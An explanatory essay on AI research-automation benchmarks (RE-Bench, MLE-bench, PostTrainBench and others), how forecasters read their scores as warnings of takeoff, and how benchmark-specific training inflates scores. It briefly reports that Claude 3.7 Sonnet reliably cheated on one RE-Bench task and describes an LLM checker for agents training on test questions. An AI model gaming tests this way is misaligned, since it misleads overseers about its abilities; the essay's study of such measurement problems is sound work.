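# Training for AI research benchmarks and the reliability of their scores as warnings of takeoff

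## Research-automation benchmarks and how forecasters read them

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. It includes collecting data, inventing algorithms and training procedures, coding experiments and interpreting the results. AI R&D automation means that AI systems do this work. It can be partial, as when an engineer has a coding assistant write a script. The blog Planned Obsolescence proposed a demanding test that counts AI R&D as fully automated if the leading AI company could fire its whole technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%.

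Takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI does much of the work of improving AI. The idea goes back at least to 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion". It rests on a feedback loop in which a better AI system does more and better research, which yields a still better system. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, the researcher Tom Davidson puts the number of top human researchers behind the biggest innovations in the "double digits", whereas a company with an AI system of equal skill could run thousands or millions of copies.

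Whether the feedback loop keeps accelerating depends largely on diminishing returns. If every improvement makes the next one harder to find, a million extra researchers may produce only a modest gain. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the empirical evidence suggests the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* concentrates on software because a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately to train its next system, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production. Experts remain split. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views at a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress toward very high automation and the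 other an early plateau. Most nonetheless agreed that an explosive scenario is possible and worth preparing for.

People want a measurement that can warn of takeoff before it happens. Toner and colleagues warn that humans could lose sight of how AI systems come about and have less time to react to what the systems can do. Both problems would be hard to spot from outside because companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a large acceleration could be under way with few visible signs. A test that anyone can run on a model looks like a way around this secrecy. It is also useful to companies that have promised extra precautions once a model reaches some level of research ability.

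METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, explains the logic of such a test in *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025). The test's tasks are easier than automating AI R&D would be, so a model that fails them very likely lacks the dangerous ability. A model that matches human experts on them is not necessarily dangerous, but it calls for a closer look.

### How the benchmarks work

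A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The benchmarks in this section test agents, which are language models inside a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a procedure for working on a task. The agent can write and run code, look at the result and try again, for hours if necessary.

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, is the one that forecasters of takeoff lean on most. It has seven environments, each a machine-learning problem on which an expert can make real headway in eight hours:

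- speeding up a training script without changing its behavior
- writing a fast routine for a graphics processor (GPU)
- repairing a model whose embeddings (the numbers that represent words inside it) someone has scrambled
- predicting the best settings for a large training run from small ones
- building a language model without some standard mathematical operations
- turning the small model GPT-2 into a chatbot by reinforcement learning
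- getting an older model to solve programming puzzles in the language Rust

The agent receives instructions, computing hardware and a starting solution that works poorly, and must return a better one. It can run the scorer while it works.

Raw results come in different units (seconds, error rates, puzzles solved), so METR puts them on a common scale:

normalized score = (result − starting solution) / (reference solution − starting solution)

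The starting solution scores 0, and the reference solution, which took an expert much longer than eight hours, scores 1. An agent can score above 1.

For the human comparison, METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts recruited from graduate students, its job applicants and its staff's professional contacts. Their average score was 0.64. The experts could use AI assistants, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) notes that this may have raised their scores.

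Wijk and colleagues, who introduced RE-Bench, found in 2024 that the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per environment. With eight hours the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 they scored about twice as high. The agents' two-hour lead was so large largely because experts spend the first hours reading the code and setting up, and so score low at that point. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives a median human score of 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Even at four times the experts' two-hour score, the agents' score was still low.

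An hour also means different things for the model and for the human experts. In its DeepSeek-V3 evaluation, METR split long time budgets into many short runs. For a four-hour result, it ran the model eight separate times for half an hour each and kept the best run. It simulated 16 hours of human work similarly, by taking the better of two experts' eight-hour attempts. This method works only where there is a way to score the attempts and identify the best one, which much of real research lacks.

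An RE-Bench score can be an average over seven, six or five tasks. METR's evaluation left out the task of predicting training settings, because a model can guess the answer by luck and is more likely to do so with many tries. Lifland and Jurkovic also dropped the task that forbids certain operations, because Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) covers more ordinary machine-learning engineering. It uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the model that best predicts some outcome from a dataset. The researchers started with 5,673 competitions, set aside the loosely vetted ones and screened the remaining 586 by hand. The agent gets the competition's description and data and has 24 hours on a machine with one GPU to submit a file of predictions. A tool checks whether the file's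 format is valid but, unlike Kaggle's site, gives no score.

The grader then places the result on the competition's old leaderboard, as though the agent had taken part, and awards a medal by Kaggle's rules:

| Medal | Under 100 teams | 100–249 teams | 250–999 teams | 1,000 teams or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze | top 40% | top 40% | top 100 | top 10% |
| Silver | top 20% | top 20% | top 50 | top 5% |
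| Gold | top 10% | top 10 | top 10, plus 0.2% of teams | top 10, plus 0.2% of teams |

The headline figure is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal. Only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions, so a perfect score would be extraordinary for a person. Chan and colleagues note that it would be less so for an agent with newer techniques than the original competitors had.

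The best agent in MLE-bench, OpenAI's o1-preview, won a medal in 16.9% of competitions, and in 34.1% with eight tries at each. The harness mattered as much as the model. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE, a harness built for Kaggle competitions, and in 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose harnesses.

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests a more basic skill, getting someone else's published code to run. It has 270 tasks drawn from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine, with three difficulty levels per paper. At the easiest level, the agent gets the program's output and only has to find the right numbers in it. At the hardest, it gets the code and a file of instructions, and must install the software, work out the right command, run it and answer questions about the results. The agent passes a task only if every answer is right. The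 best agent managed 21% at the hardest level. Siegel and colleagues argue that reproducing old work is a necessary step toward doing new work, which is plausible, but it may be only a small step.

Of the four benchmarks, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the loop behind takeoff, because it has an AI system train another AI system. Post-training is the stage that turns a raw language model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. The agent gets one of four small raw models, one of seven target benchmarks, internet access and ten hours on a single H100 GPU, but no starter code or training data. Its score is the trained model's result on the target benchmark. A language model checks the logs for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and if it finds any, the run gets the untrained model's score.

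To combine the seven targets, Rank and colleagues weight each one by

w = 1 / (score of the official assistant version − score of the raw model)

and rescale the weights so that they add up to one. Targets on which professional post-training gains little therefore count for more. A point on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, weighs about three times as much as a point on BFCL, a test of whether a model can call software functions correctly.

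The best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions post-trained by the models' developers. The raw models scored 7.5%, but they reached 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples. A good part of the agents' gain may therefore have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format. Agents have since improved. On one of the four models, *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists 36.5% for an OpenAI agent and 44.8% for the official version.

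*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) compares research-automation benchmarks by the stages of research they cover. According to the paper, RE-Bench, MLE-bench and PostTrainBench involve forming hypotheses, implementing them, running experiments and analyzing results, while CORE-Bench involves all but the first. In all four, someone other than the agent chose the problem and the measure of success. Toner and colleagues count choosing between research ideas and deciding how to allocate computing power among a research scientist's main tasks, and none of these benchmarks tests either much.

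### Scores that combine many tasks

A single benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty. Models' scores start near zero and rise until the benchmark is saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish strong models. Two measures pool tasks to address this problem.

The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks for it: 66 tiny ones that take a person seconds, 97 software tasks from a collection named HCAST that run from a minute to about 30 hours, and the seven RE-Bench environments. They timed skilled people, usually taking the geometric mean of the successful attempts, and ran the models on the same tasks. For each model they then fitted a curve of the form

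P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

where t is the time a task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When t equals h the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

A horizon of one hour means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks of this kind that take a person an hour. It does not mean that the model works for an hour, or that it can do everything people do in an hour. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were roughly a fifth as long as at 50%.

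RE-Bench has no natural pass mark, so METR counts a run as a success if it reaches the average score of experts who worked for seven to nine hours. Anything that raises RE-Bench scores therefore also slightly raises METR's time horizon.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organization Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. It borrows from the theory behind school examinations, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. The index treats a model's result on a benchmark as σ(α · (C − D)), where σ is the logistic function, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch AI fits these values to all the results at once. Two models that never took the same benchmark can therefore be compared,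 provided that other models' results link the benchmarks they took. Pooling reduces the effect of quirks in single benchmarks, but it cannot remove a distortion that affects most of them in the same direction.

### From a score to a forecast

A research-automation score measures performance on some tasks, and forecasters use it to estimate how fast AI will improve. They first infer research skill from the score, meaning the ability to do AI research in general, including work that no benchmark covers. They then infer the speed of progress from research skill.

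Lifland and Jurkovic spell out the argument more fully than most. They extrapolate RE-Bench scores to 1.5, which they equate with roughly the best human performance and treat as saturation. They then list what an agent at that level would still lack to be a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task that a leading company's best engineer can, far faster and more cheaply. The agent would have to handle longer projects and much larger codebases, work without a scorer to check against, juggle several projects at once and know the company's specialized methods. They estimate how many months of progress at the 2024 pace it would take to close each gap.

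These estimates are mostly judgment. For learning to work without supplied feedback, Lifland's median was six months and Jurkovic's was three months, while two professional forecasters estimated just over 18 months.

Lifland and Jurkovic think that agents able to saturate RE-Bench might make many AI researchers 50% more productive. But experiments would still have to wait for computing power, so algorithms might improve only about 15% faster. Jurkovic assumes that algorithms account for half of AI progress, so overall progress would be about 7 or 8% faster. On this view, saturating RE-Bench is a useful marker of progress towards takeoff but still falls far short of it.

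Others make the inference less formally. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reviewed the public evidence and estimated at least a 60% chance of AI R&D with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

Critics doubt that benchmark scores can reliably warn of takeoff. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that scores may not reflect how much work companies have automated. They would rather track measures such as how researchers spend their time and how R&D spending divides between labor and capital. Toner and colleagues judge existing benchmarks insufficient for forecasting. They add that even better data might not settle the dispute, because the two camps hold different assumptions about how AI research works. Better testing would not remove this limit on using AI systems' research skill to predict how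 fast AI will progress.

Optimization pressure causes trouble earlier in the argument, when the forecaster infers research skill from a score. Optimization pressure is any training, tuning or selection that favors whatever raises a given score. Part of the resulting increase reflects research skill, and the rest is benchmark-specific gain, which does not carry over to other research work. The forecaster sees only the total. If benchmark-specific gain makes up a growing share of it, the forecaster credits the model with skill it lacks, and this error affects every later step of the argument.

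Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The benchmarks contain small examples. Chan and colleagues graded MLE-bench against Kaggle's hidden leaderboard because human competitors sometimes overfit to the public one. In PostTrainBench, an agent with ten hours and one GPU trained Google's small Gemma model to score 89% on function calling, where Google's own version scored 67%. Google's version was still the better model overall, because Google had trained it as a general assistant and the agent had trained only for that test.

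Developers can train their own agents to do well on a benchmark, as that agent did with Gemma. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that produces post-training tasks in bulk, which can be used to teach a model the skill that PostTrainBench measures. METR keeps most HCAST tasks private to make such training less likely, but a developer that can make similar tasks does not need the exact ones.

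Training for these benchmarks need not make their scores less informative. The tasks resemble parts of real research, and practice on them could teach skills that researchers use every day. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, one of the METR researchers behind the time horizon, accepted as "basically a legitimate concern" that developers' focus on software makes their models look more capable than they are at other work. He also thought that if the training methods are general, extending them to other work might be fairly easy.

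A commenter under the LessWrong post *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* guessed that time horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks that companies can train on, and every seven months on more realistic work. Another commenter asked what the guess was based on. At those rates, time horizons would grow eight- to sixteenfold in a year on the benchmarks, and a little more than threefold on the more realistic work.

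## How models come to be trained for these benchmarks

A developer can raise a model's score on a research-automation benchmark in several ways. From weakest to strongest, these are picking the version of the model that scores best, tuning the harness, training the model on tasks like those in the benchmark, and training it on the benchmark's own tasks or on leaked solutions. The first two don't change the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

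Most of the published evidence comes from MLE-bench Lite, the 22 easiest competitions in MLE-bench. Each competition is worth 4.5 percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two models can result from a single medal.

### Picking a version and tuning the harness

Training produces many versions of a model, and if a developer releases the one with the highest benchmark score, some of that score is luck. *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of Alibaba's Qwen models had an average medal rate of 37.9% over three runs of MLE-bench Lite, with a standard error of 5.5 points. That implies a standard deviation of roughly 9 points between single runs, though three runs give only a crude estimate. With that spread, a developer that tested five equally good versions once each and reported the highest score would overstate performance by about 11 points on average. Running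 the chosen version again and reporting the new score removes this error, but the developer may still have chosen a version that happens to suit the benchmark over one that does better research.

Tuning the harness can change the score further. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in three harnesses. It won medals in 9.1% of the competitions with AIRA, 18.2% with ReAct and 27.3% with AIDE. No harness is best for every model. Du and colleagues found that MiniMax M3 won medals in 68.2% of competitions in their own harness and 54.5% in OpenAI's Codex, while GLM-5.3 did slightly better in Anthropic's Claude Code than in Du and colleagues' harness.

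Du and colleagues also tested how much of a harness's gain carries over to new problems. They gave several models four hours each to write a harness for a small fixed model, GPT-4.1-nano, with the 30 AIME mathematics problems from 2025 for practice. They then tested the harnesses on the problems from three other years. The harness written by the Qwen model raised accuracy from 21.1% to 28.9% on the practice problems, but only from 20.0% to 23.3% on the others, so less than half of the gain carried over. For the harness written by the much larger Kimi K3, about four fifths of the gain carried over. Both harnesses also called the small model several times per problem, so part of each gain came from using more computing power.

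### What one training step involves

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Zhou and colleagues use a common version called GRPO, in which the model makes several attempts at the same task. In each attempt it writes some code, the environment runs the code, and the model reads the output and revises, for up to 20 turns. A scorer then compares the final predictions with hidden answers and converts the result into a reward. The algorithm works out how far each attempt's reward lies above or below the group's average:

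advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Finally, the algorithm adjusts the weights so that the reasoning and code in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. Limits on the size of the change keep one lucky attempt from distorting the model.

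Under Zhou and colleagues' reward, a model earns up to 0.1 for formatting its reasoning properly and 0.3 for a valid file of predictions. It earns a further 0.1 for beating the median competitor, 0.2 each for reaching bronze and silver, and 0.1 for gold. Suppose four attempts at a task earn 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. Their mean is 0.475 and their standard deviation about 0.29, so their advantages are about −1.3, −0.3, 0.1 and 1.5. Training mostly reinforces the silver-medal attempt and discourages the one that produced no valid file. If all four had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task.

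Reinforcement learning is slow for machine-learning tasks because the environment has to run a whole training pipeline every time the agent tries out its code. In software repair, by comparison, tests can run in seconds. Zhou and colleagues measured an average of 196 seconds per code run on MLE-bench competitions. At that rate, an attempt with 20 runs takes over an hour, and the algorithm needs several attempts for each update. A developer can run attempts in parallel, but the update still has to wait for the slowest one. Du and colleagues found that under GRPO, the part of the system that updates the weights spent 87.6% of its time waiting.

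Updating as soon as any attempt finishes avoids the wait but biases the training, as Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, show. In a training period of length T, the number of samples of a solution x is about

nₓ ≈ π(x) · T / Δtₓ

where π(x) is the probability that the model chooses x, and Δtₓ is how long x takes to run. A solution that runs in one minute therefore gets ten times as many updates as a ten-minute solution that the model chooses equally often. In a text-classification competition, their model settled on a simple logistic regression that ran in under a second, although slower solutions scored better. Yang and colleagues corrected the bias by multiplying each update by the solution's running time, which cancels Δtₓ.

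### Training on similar tasks

In *MLE-Dojo*, Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 200 Kaggle competitions in a form suited to such training. They took 68 from MLE-bench and 74 from a benchmark called DSBench, prepared another 75 themselves, and removed duplicates. The reward is roughly the share of human competitors that the agent beats, and unlike in MLE-bench, the agent receives a score after every submission. The researchers tested eight existing models but trained none, so they did not measure whether training raises scores on MLE-bench or any other benchmark.

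The competitions are split into 150 for training and 50 for evaluation. Since 68 of them came from MLE-bench, at least 18 MLE-bench competitions must be in the training set. Anyone who trains a model on all 150 and then reports its MLE-bench score has therefore trained it on part of the test.

*ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write new tasks. GPT-5 proposed 1,000 research topics, matched most of them to real datasets, and wrote starter code and a scorer for each. After automatic debugging, 555 tasks ran from start to finish. GPT-5 attempted each up to 256 times, and the researchers kept about 17,000 of its 34,000 recorded attempts for smaller Qwen models to imitate. Training by imitation, called supervised fine-tuning, avoids the slow loop of reinforcement learning because the smaller models run no experiments while they learn.

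Cai and colleagues tested the results on three benchmarks instead of MLE-bench. They compared their own task descriptions with those in two of the three, MLGym and MLAgentBench, and found no eight-word sequence in common. Six of their tasks scored above 0.6 for similarity in meaning to the nearest test task, where 1 is identical, and none scored above 0.7.

Training raised the overall MLGym score by 6 to 9%, depending on model size. On MLAgentBench, the 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.13 to 0.42, though with large variation between runs. The models also found better settings for training a small language model in the third benchmark, AutoResearch. The pipeline produces its tasks in MLGym's format, and Cai and colleagues accept that familiarity with the format may have helped the models on MLGym. In a version of the experiment with a weaker teacher than GPT-5, the MLGym gain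 was about 3%. That gain is hard to distinguish from noise, since the untrained 14-billion-parameter model scored 1.71, 0.62 and 0.91 in three runs with different random seeds.

Zhou and colleagues made reinforcement learning practical by shrinking the datasets. Their system, SandMLE, uses language models to extract a competition's structure, apply it to a new subject and invent a hidden rule that determines the right answers. For example, a competition about classifying pictures of animals can become one about grading damaged roads, where the share of edge pixels, plus some blur, determines the grade. The original competitions had about four million data points on average, while the new tasks have 50 to 200. The average time to run the code fell from 196 seconds to 14.

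This process turned 60 competitions into 848 training tasks. All 60 came from MLE-bench's medium, hard and development splits. Zhou and colleagues tested the model on the 22 easy competitions, which were new to it. A score on all 75 competitions would not be a clean test of a model trained this way, because its training tasks were made from many of the same competitions.

*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a larger collection of 5,758 tasks, built from earlier benchmarks, Kaggle datasets and Kaggle competitions. Its developers excluded every competition that appears in MLE-bench. They trained the model, by imitation and then reinforcement learning, to draft, improve, debug and combine programs. They then tested it with a harness that relies on the same four operations.

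MLExpert, from October 2026, has the highest score of these systems. Du and colleagues built 154 tasks from old Kaggle competitions, took 134 from MLE-Dojo and made more from 164 papers in the Nature family of journals. They removed any task that overlapped with MLE-bench or with NatureBench, a benchmark in which agents try to match the results of such papers.

The training had three stages. Imitating recorded attempts at general coding and tool-use tasks raised the Qwen model's medal rate from 37.9% to 47.0%. Imitating stronger models' work on the machine-learning and science tasks raised it to 62.1%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 72.7%. Du and colleagues reward the model after each experiment instead of at the end of the attempt, which cut the share of time spent waiting from 87.6% to 39.3%. When they applied GRPO from the same starting point, the medal rate was 56.1%, compared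 with the 62.1% reached before reinforcement learning. That difference is within the noise, but suitable tasks alone are evidently not enough to raise the score.

These are the medal rates on MLE-bench Lite before and after training:

| Trained system | Model size (parameters) | Harness | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SandMLE | 8 billion | ReAct | 13.6% | 22.7% |
| SandMLE | 14 billion | ReAct | 18.2% | 22.7% |
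| SandMLE | 14 billion | AIDE | 27.3% | 31.8% |
| SandMLE | 14 billion | AIRA | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| SandMLE | 30 billion | ReAct | 13.6% | 27.3% |
| SandMLE | 30 billion | AIDE | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| SandMLE | 30 billion | AIRA | 18.2% | 27.3% |
| Frontis-MA1 | 30 billion | its own | 34.9% | 53.0% |
| Frontis-MA1 | 35 billion | its own | 39.4% | 60.6% |
| MLExpert | 35 billion | its own | 37.9% | 72.7% |
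| MLExpert | 35 billion | Claude Code | 42.4% | 69.7% |

SandMLE's gains look more impressive as percentages than as medals. Zhou and colleagues report a relative improvement of 66.9% for the smallest model, which went from three medals to five. The largest model won three more medals in ReAct, the harness it was trained in, but no additional medals in AIDE.

MLExpert went from about 8 medals to 16, a gain too large to put down to luck. The gain was smaller in Claude Code, at 27 points compared with 35 in the home harness. About a fifth of the improvement could have been skill at using that harness, but with only three runs of each, the difference could also be chance.

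Even without the overlapping competitions, the training reward resembles the benchmark's scoring. Zhou and colleagues and Du and colleagues both base the reward on medal thresholds, which MLE-bench also uses to score models. In MLExpert's training, an experiment receives a reward of −1 if the model's code crashes, about −0.4 for a valid result below the medals, about 1 for bronze or silver, and about 2 for gold.

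### Training on the benchmark itself

Yang and colleagues trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 12 of MLE-bench's competitions, using the benchmark's own grader to compute the reward. They trained it on each competition until it stopped improving, which took one to three days on eight GPUs. Its best results were on average 22% better than those of Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no such training. On a task of identifying plant species from their leaves, the small model's error measure fell from 0.884 to 0.124, compared with 0.436 for Claude.

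The comparison favors the small model. Yang and colleagues graded its best attempt out of 128, and they chose competitions on which it could already produce a valid answer. They present the training as a way to solve a given problem, and it may be a good one for someone who needs only that problem solved. But the result would be almost worthless as a measure of research skill, because they trained each copy of the model for days on a single competition.

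*Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports training a 4-billion-parameter model on 22 MLE-bench tasks with a method that accounts for running time. The method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 19.2% on average, excluding the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements.

METR has tried to keep its tasks out of training. In notes published with *RE-Bench* (2024), METR informally asks people not to publish unprotected solutions, give the tasks to services that may train on them, or use them to train or improve frontier models. It makes an exception for developing tests of dangerous capabilities. The license allows free use of the tasks, so the request is not binding. METR also keeps some solutions in password-protected files, but the notes include the password. This should keep web scrapers from collecting the solutions for training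 by accident, but it would not stop a developer who wanted them.

The request also covers only METR's own material, and a model can practice very similar work elsewhere. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* includes training an agent to train NanoGPT, a small language model, to a target quality as quickly as possible. In one edit, the agent rewrote part of the training code as a faster GPU routine in the language Triton. Two of RE-Bench's seven environments involve closely related work: speeding up a training script and writing a fast GPU routine in Triton.

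### What developers buy and build

The published training sets are small compared with what AI companies can afford. For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at companies that sell RL environments or train models on them. They cite a September 2025 report by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. Several interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. At those prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, compared with the 5,758 that Frontis-MA1's developers had.

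Buyers care how hard the tasks are. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3% of the time, since it learns nothing from a task it always fails. One suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. A company that follows this advice keeps replacing tasks as the model improves, so over time it can train the model on many more tasks than are in use at any moment.

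It is unclear how many of the tasks involve AI research. The interviewees named coding and office work, such as filing expense reports, as the main areas of growth, which suggests that research tasks are a small part of the market. But they also told Barber and Denain that developers build environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities confidential and partly because they have their own expertise in fields like AI research. Research tasks are therefore among the least likely to appear on the market, even if developers train on many of them.

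Some sellers work on tasks close to the benchmarks. Prime Intellect has offered payments for new environments, including AI research tasks such as training NanoGPT quickly and environments based on prominent benchmarks. Sellers often do not know how customers use their products. A customer might train on an environment directly, use it to record good attempts for a model to imitate, or keep it as a test. An employee of one seller estimated that training accounts for 10 to 20 times as many requests as testing.

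An outsider who sees a company's RE-Bench or MLE-bench score therefore usually cannot tell whether the model was trained on ten similar tasks or a hundred thousand. Exclusive deals make this harder because they leave one company with tasks that nobody else can inspect or compare with the benchmark. Two founders said these deals cost four to five times as much as ordinary ones.

### Whether practice on such tasks teaches research

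Practice can build real skill, which is the best reply to the worry about this training. A model that spends thousands of hours preparing data, training other models and working out why a run failed is doing much of what a junior machine-learning engineer does. A forecaster who dismissed the resulting rise in its score as test preparation would miss the development that the benchmark is meant to detect.

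MLExpert's work on a competition to recognize birds from sound recordings shows what such learning might look like. The version trained only by imitation improved its solution from 0.60 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the version with reinforcement learning improved from 0.58 to 0.964. That version started with a standard statistical model, switched to networks that others had already trained on audio, and then adjusted the training schedule and averaged several saved versions. None of these techniques is specific to birds or to Kaggle. However, this is a single case that Du and colleagues picked as representative, so it is useful as an illustration of the argument but weak as evidence for it.

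The transfer results are better evidence. Du and colleagues tested MLExpert on 12 tasks from MLS-Bench-Lite, in which the agent improves one component of a research pipeline, such as the method for compressing a model's weights. The average score rose from 0.32 to 0.43, with improvements on ten tasks, a tie on one and a decline on one. Four tasks account for nearly nine tenths of the total gain, so most of the improvements were small. In the AIME experiment, the harness that MLExpert wrote scored 43.7% on the unseen years, compared with 23.3% for the one written by the untrained Qwen model. Neither kind of task closely resembles a Kaggle competition, so pure test preparation would be unlikely to help with both.

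NatureBench supports the reply less clearly. On a ten-task version of the benchmark, *Frontis-MA1* reports that training raised the number of tasks on which the model matched the best published result from five to seven. Changing only the harness raised the number from two to five. MLExpert went from four to seven, but Du and colleagues had trained it on science tasks built in the same way as NatureBench's, so its gain is another case of practice on similar tasks. Frontis-MA1's result comes closer to a test of transfer, but a difference of two tasks is very weak evidence.

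MLExpert and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a larger model, both won medals in 72.7% of the MLE-bench Lite competitions when run in the same harness. If they were equally skilled at this kind of work, they should also do about equally well on other benchmarks. GPT-5.5 matched the published result on all ten NatureBench tasks and MLExpert on seven, which suggests that MLExpert's medal rate overstates its skill. But MLExpert beat the published result by more than 10% on five tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so on only four. The comparison is weak evidence because the two ran in different harnesses on NatureBench and MLExpert had only one run. Measuring the benchmark-specific gain would require an experiment designed for that purpose.

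The reply seems right about one part of research, since training on these tasks appears to make models better at improving a given metric through repeated experiments, including on problems they have not practiced. But in every transfer test above, as in the benchmarks, the agent is given a problem and a measure of success. Forecasters still have to guess whether the training also helps models choose problems or work without a scorer.

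The results also come from fairly small models, which had elementary mistakes to unlearn. The 30-billion-parameter model that Zhou and colleagues trained produced a valid file in 68.2% of competitions before training and in all of them afterwards. Cai and colleagues found that their untrained models mostly failed by repeating the same useless edits, and that training largely stopped this. Avoiding such mistakes helps with almost any task, so it is not surprising that the gains transferred. Frontier models seldom get stuck like this, so any gains they make from practice must come from something else, and experiments on small models are weak evidence of how much those gains would transfer.

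## Separating research skill from benchmark-specific gain

### A model of what a score contains

A forecaster can think of a research-automation score as a sum of three parts:

score = research skill + benchmark-specific gain + noise

Noise is random variation in a model's score from one run of a benchmark to the next. Benchmark-specific gain persists across runs because it comes from how the developer trained the model or tuned its harness.

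Suppose a model scores one point above the average. If the three parts vary independently from model to model, and each follows a bell curve, the forecaster's estimate of its skill should be above average by

Var(skill) / (Var(skill) + Var(gain) + Var(noise))

points. Var stands for variance, which measures how widely a quantity differs between models. The fraction is the share of the differences in scores that comes from skill.

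Suppose skill has a variance of 1, noise has a variance of 0.25, and every model has the same benchmark-specific gain. Skill then accounts for 1/1.25, or 0.80, of the variance in scores. If the gain also has a variance of 1, that fraction falls to 1/2.25, or 0.44. A one-point lead in score then implies an expected lead in skill of 0.44 points, down from 0.80. The forecaster is also less certain of a model's skill after seeing its score, with the standard deviation rising from 0.45 to 0.75.

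Running the benchmark more often barely helps. Averaging four runs cuts the variance of the noise to about 0.06, which raises the fraction from 0.44 to 0.48, and more runs cannot raise it above 0.50. Averaging several benchmarks works better if a model's gain on one is unrelated to its gain on another. With five such benchmarks, the fraction returns to 0.80. But if a developer trains for all five at once, the gains rise and fall together, and the fraction stays just below 0.50. Composite scores like the Epoch Capabilities Index have the same weakness.

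The assumption that skill and gain are independent is doubtful. Developers with weaker models may train harder for benchmarks because they have more to prove, or the companies with the best models may also buy the most training tasks. The fraction would be 0.40 if the covariance between skill and gain were −0.5, and 0.46 if it were 0.5. The conclusion therefore depends much less on this assumption than on how much the gain varies.

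### Four cases and the harm they do

The harm from a benchmark-specific gain depends on which models have it. In the next table, whose numbers are also invented, developer A releases one model in 2025 and another in 2026, and developer B releases one in 2026.

| | A, 2025 | A, 2026 | B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill without training for the benchmark | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Score if every model gains one point | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
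| Score if the gain grows from zero in 2025 to one point in 2026 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Score if only A's models gain one point | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Score if training in 2026 adds one point of real skill | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

A benchmark-specific gain that is the same for every model does not affect comparisons between models. It matters only when someone compares a score with a fixed standard, such as the average of human experts. If the gain is one point, a model that appears to match the experts would really be one point below them.

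Benchmark-specific gain that grows over time distorts comparisons between models from different years. In the table, Developer A's skill rises by one point and its score by two, so a forecaster who extends the trend in scores expects progress at twice the true rate. Comparisons between models from the same year remain sound.

If company A trains for the benchmark and company B doesn't, A's own trend is accurate, but A appears ahead of B even though B has the more skilled model. A regulator who used the scores to decide which company to watch most closely would pick the wrong one.

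When the training adds real skill, the scores are accurate and the likely mistake is to distrust them. A forecaster who subtracted a point as test preparation would miss half of A's progress. A growing benchmark-specific gain would produce identical scores, so a forecaster can't distinguish the two cases from the scores alone. Most training probably adds both real skill and benchmark-specific gain, since small models trained on Kaggle-style tasks also improved somewhat on other work.

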